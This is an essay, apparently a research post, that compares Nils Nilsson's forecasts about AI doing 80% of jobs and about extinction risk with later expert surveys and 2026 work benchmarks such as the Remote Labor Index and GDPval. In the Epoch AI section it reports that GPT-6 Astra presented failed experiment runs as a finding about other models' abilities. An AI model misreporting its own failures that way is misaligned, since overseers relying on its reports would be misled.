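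A panel of experts in 2026 gave much later dates than the markets. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' median is the same as Nilsson's middle date, but the match is misleading.

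The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened. The typical expert therefore gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), against Nilsson's 50%, and an 80% chance by 2100, against his 90%. By the same calculation, the panel's chance reaches 50% only around 2057. Multiplying one median by another is rough, since few individuals will have given both. The panelists were also predicting when experts will agree that AGI exists, which may be years after it arrives.

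The panel's definition also differs from Nilsson's. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This standard is far more demanding than Nilsson's for a financial examiner, but it doesn't cover physical jobs such as roofer's helper. An AI could meet it while able to do only the 14 desk jobs among the 22 jobs Nilsson showed his students, or do 80% of all jobs about as well as an average worker without meeting it.

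Some evidence suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast was also that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. This error of several months is in the same direction as the 13-year shift, though an error on one benchmark doesn't show that 2050 is wrong.

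By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI was speeding up AI research (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). That date is the early end of a range, so it is more comparable to Nilsson's 10% date than to his 2050 date. Croxton also quotes these experts because they changed their minds, so they are not a representative sample of the field.

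### Extinction

Nilsson's view of the danger was typical of the people Kruel interviewed. AI Impacts concludes that most of them found extinction through AI implausible. Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin said 0.001, ten times Nilsson's figure, while Brandon Rohrer said below 1% and Peter Gacs near 1%. The exception was Michael Dyer, who considered it certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

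Later surveys produced much higher probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a mean probability of 18% that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean was 24% in the AGI group, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers, so here too the most enthusiastic group raised the overall figure. In 2023 AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)". The 2023 mean was 9%, which is the figure to compare with the earlier 18%, because a few very worried people can raise a mean without moving the median.

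All of these answers are conditional on HLMI being achieved and have no deadline, whereas Nilsson's 0.01% covered the current century. A 2022 forecasting exercise that Grace and colleagues cite is a better match, because its participants estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, or 38 and 300 times Nilsson's estimate. Differences in wording can't explain a gap that large, so Nilsson must have thought the danger was much smaller than they did.

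Wording makes smaller differences hard to interpret. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen *because people could not control the AI*. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A third group, who considered only the next 100 years, also gave a median of 5%, which suggests that people paid little attention to the time limit.

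Researchers may have grown more worried since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, since stopping wasn't an option in 2023.

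### How fast superintelligence would follow

Nilsson differed from the surveys much more on speed, giving human-level AI a 90% chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors among them gave 5% and 50%. A decade later, the medians in AI Impacts' survey were 10% and 60%, for machines vastly better than humans at all professions.

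The forecasts differ partly because Kruel asked about an AI that modifies itself and the surveys did not. When AI Impacts described a similar feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up its own improvement, 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct and 47% thought it was unlikely to be. Bostrom, like Nilsson, expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI sooner than the respondents to Bostrom's survey did. But unlike Nilsson, he also thought an extremely bad outcome was more likely than they did.

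## How many of Nilsson's jobs AI can do as 2030 approaches

In December 2026, the first of Nilsson's three dates, 2030, is little more than three years away. AI now does a large and fast-growing share of the desk work researchers have tested it on, but it has shown much less ability at manual work. None of the tests measures the percentage of jobs AI can do, so comparing their results with his 80% threshold requires deciding what the 80% is a percentage of.

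### Occupations, workers or tasks

A job can mean an occupation such as dishwasher, a post that one worker holds, or a bundle of tasks. LessWrong readers noticed the first two meanings when they discussed the interview. One of them pointed out that if all occupations count equally, AI has to be able to floss horses' teeth as soon as a single person makes a living doing it. That job hardly matters if occupations are weighted by their number of workers.

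The choice can determine whether AI has reached the threshold. Take an invented economy of 100 workers in five occupations, each made up of ten tasks:

| Occupation | Workers | Tasks machines can do, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 50 | 4 |
| Paralegal | 30 | 10 |
| Bookkeeper | 10 | 10 |
| Translator | 5 | 10 |
| Proofreader | 5 | 10 |

Machines can do four of the five occupations in full (80%), but only half the workers are in those four (50%). Machines can do 44 of the 50 tasks (88%).

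Nilsson's wording fits the count of occupations best, since he referred Kruel to his 2005 test, which scored machines that way.

Researchers find tasks easier to measure than whole jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks, using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They derived the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across a broad range of tasks, and seldom improves suddenly on just a few.

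A gradual rise in the share of tasks AI can do could produce a sudden rise in the share of jobs it can do. Suppose every job has 20 essential tasks, and AI has the same independent chance of being able to do each one. At 90% per task, it can do all 20 in 12% of jobs (0.9^20), and at 99% it can do all 20 in 82%. To reach Nilsson's 80% of jobs, it would need about 98.9% per task. In reality the tasks AI can't do will cluster in certain jobs, which weakens the effect, but a score of 80% on tasks will usually still mean much less than 80% of jobs.

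### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an employment test for desk work. This benchmark contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

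An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in almost half of the deliverables and missing parts in more than a third. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. The projects Manus automated were mostly cheap, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so weighting by price would cut its score to 1.2%.

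The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the gain came from better test conditions. In the mid-2026 round, the testers gave each model a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. They let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the median price of the human work. Nilsson's threshold sets no limit on cost, so it allows such help.

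Scoring still requires human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges don't do reliably.

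The score of 41.3% is a percentage of projects, not occupations. AI might do every project in some occupations and none in the rest, or about 41% of the projects in each. In the second case it could not do any occupation as well as a person, because clients would reject about three in five of its projects. The truth seems to be in between. Models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but the mid-2026 models still failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Success did not fall on projects that take people longer, so the kind of work mattered more than its length.

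Even a perfect score would cover only part of the employment test, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. Their 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. But they compare AI with experienced freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. Nilsson asked only for AI that does a job as well as people do, and many people do their jobs less well than these freelancers.

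### Why a 74% score isn't 74% of jobs

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers more occupations and gives much higher scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, OpenAI picked 44 of the highest-paying occupations in nine large industries, choosing only those where at least 60% of the work is non-physical. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and experts compared AI's output with a professional's. In the first results, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47.6% of 220 tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reported. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model scored roughly 74%.

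That figure is close to Nilsson's threshold, but it isn't a percentage of jobs. GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval task is a single piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, while a Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission. A job is larger still, since the worker also has to find out what needs doing, deal with other people and fix what goes wrong.

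Newer GDPval results are harder to use because they don't show how often a model matches a person. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark and reports Elo ratings, which rank models by how often one beats another in direct comparison. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. These rankings can also differ from those on the Remote Labor Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on this version of GDPval, although it automates only half as many freelance projects.

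Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested models on the staff's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output with the checklist they would use for an employee, on which 100% means the task could be handed over to the model. In October the two leading models averaged 65%, and the staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

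In November Epoch AI tested six models, including newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

A strict examiner would therefore give AI zero on this set of tasks, but the way the tasks are selected makes a zero more likely. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If staff keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI will keep scoring zero on the rest. A fixed list like Nilsson's avoids this problem. Epoch AI's researchers also do more specialized work than most people,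 so their standard is a poor guide to whether AI can do the jobs of proofreaders or clerks.

### The manual jobs

Even if AI could already do every desk job in the sample that Nilsson showed his students, it would still have to do four of the eight manual jobs to reach 80%. The Remote Labor Index includes no physical work, and GDPval includes it only as a minor part of some occupations.

Among physical jobs, AI has gone furthest in driving. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities for several years. But roads have lanes, signs and rules, and a car only needs to steer, brake and accelerate. A restaurant dishwasher has to scrape plates of every shape, load the machine, and stack the clean dishes without breaking them. A roofer's helper carries materials over uneven surfaces in changing weather. A home health aide may have to lift a frail person out of bed, and even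 one mistake in a thousand lifts would be too many.

The newest general models can control robots to some extent. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2 controlling robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat the other leading models that Anthropic ran in the same setup, as well as most AI systems built specifically for robots. These are single actions, some of them in simulation, and far less than a shift in a kitchen requires.

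The result is important because nobody had trained Fable 5.2 for some of these tasks. Nilsson wanted educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, and a model that transfers its general knowledge to a robot's arms comes closer to that than a machine built only to wash dishes. If this kind of transfer keeps improving, engineers won't need a separate research project for each manual occupation. They will still need to build robots that have sensitive and durable enough hands and work reliably for months around people. Three or four years is a short time to achieve this for the work of a roofer's helper or a home health aide, though perhaps not for dishwashing.

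### What employers have adopted

AI is used much less across occupations than the benchmarks would suggest. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) analyze Anthropic's ratings of 756 occupations by how much people use its models for the work. The median rating is zero, computer programmers have the highest at 0.745, and only 67 occupations (8.9%) are above 0.30. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers are also near the top, while occupations that depend on operating and controlling equipment tend to be near the bottom.

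The 8.9% doesn't measure the share of jobs AI can do, because the data covers one company's products, and people may not use AI for work it could do, or may use it for work it does badly. In 78.7% of the interactions, people worked with the AI, for example by correcting its drafts or learning from it, rather than just handing it a task to complete.

Freelance work shows that AI adoption can grow without replacing workers to the same extent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents research with Upwork showing that demand has shifted between kinds of freelance work as AI use has grown, while AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. So clients are still hiring people on the marketplace that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index, partly for work that AI has created. This is closer to Brynjolfsson's augmentation than to the mass unemployment Nilsson feared.

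Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has not changed employment much in the economy as a whole either. This is weak evidence about how close AI is to Nilsson's threshold. Epoch AI's staff handed over chart-making only when a model could do it acceptably most of the time, and if other employers do the same, AI could improve for years with little effect on employment. A fall in employment would be ambiguous too, since employers also cut hiring when interest rates rise or demand weakens, and some may cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later.

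### Were recent forecasts too slow?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, argues that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies has underestimated recent progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

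Mathematics is a favorable case because a computer or a specialist can check an answer, but nobody can check a marriage counselor's work that way. Todd also found, however, that forecasters underestimated revenue, which depends on whether customers find AI useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

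Some forecasters did not underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025, and their median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and too high on a test of software repairs. These forecasters were unusually optimistic, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they too underestimated revenue, expecting $16 billion for three leading companies that made $30.4 billion.

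The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for Todd's case than mathematics is, because its projects are so varied. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's odds of success rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10, doubling roughly every two and a half months. At that pace, the score would pass 80% around the middle of 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, since the testers improved the setup during that period and the remaining projects may be the hardest. But even if progress were several times slower, the score would still pass 80% before 2030.

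Nilsson's 10% therefore looks too low for the desk jobs on his list. It is easier to defend for the whole list, because AI would also have to do about half of the manual jobs, where no measurement shows comparable progress. AI would also have to handle clients, colleagues and unclear instructions, which the benchmarks mostly leave out.

### How to score the 2030 forecast

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Nilsson gave 10%, and a straight line between the Kruel medians of 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2035 gives 30% by 2030. If both forecasts were about the same event, they would score as follows:

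| Outcome in 2030 | Nilsson's 10% | A 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI has not reached the threshold | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| AI has reached the threshold | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Nilsson's forecast would score slightly better than the other if AI misses the threshold and much worse if AI reaches it. If the true chance of reaching it is *p*, his expected score is 0.01 + 0.8*p* and the other forecast's is 0.09 + 0.4*p*, where lower is better. These are equal when *p* is 20%, so his forecast is better only if the true chance is below that.

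The forecasts were about different events because Kruel's later wording left out manual work. AI could meet the later standard by 2030 and still be unable to do 80% of the jobs on Nilsson's list. Nilsson would then score 0.01 and the others 0.49, but that would not show he had better judgment about the question they answered.

One result can't show whether Nilsson was well calibrated, that is, whether about one in ten of the events he gave a 10% chance actually happen. His forecasts for 2050 and 2100 will add little because they concern the same event, and if it happens before 2030, that would settle all three forecasts.

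An examiner would also have to decide, before knowing the answer, which list of occupations to use, how good the work must be, and whether "by 2030" means the first day of that year or the last. A year's difference matters even for a forecast that runs to 2100, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 percentage points in about a year.
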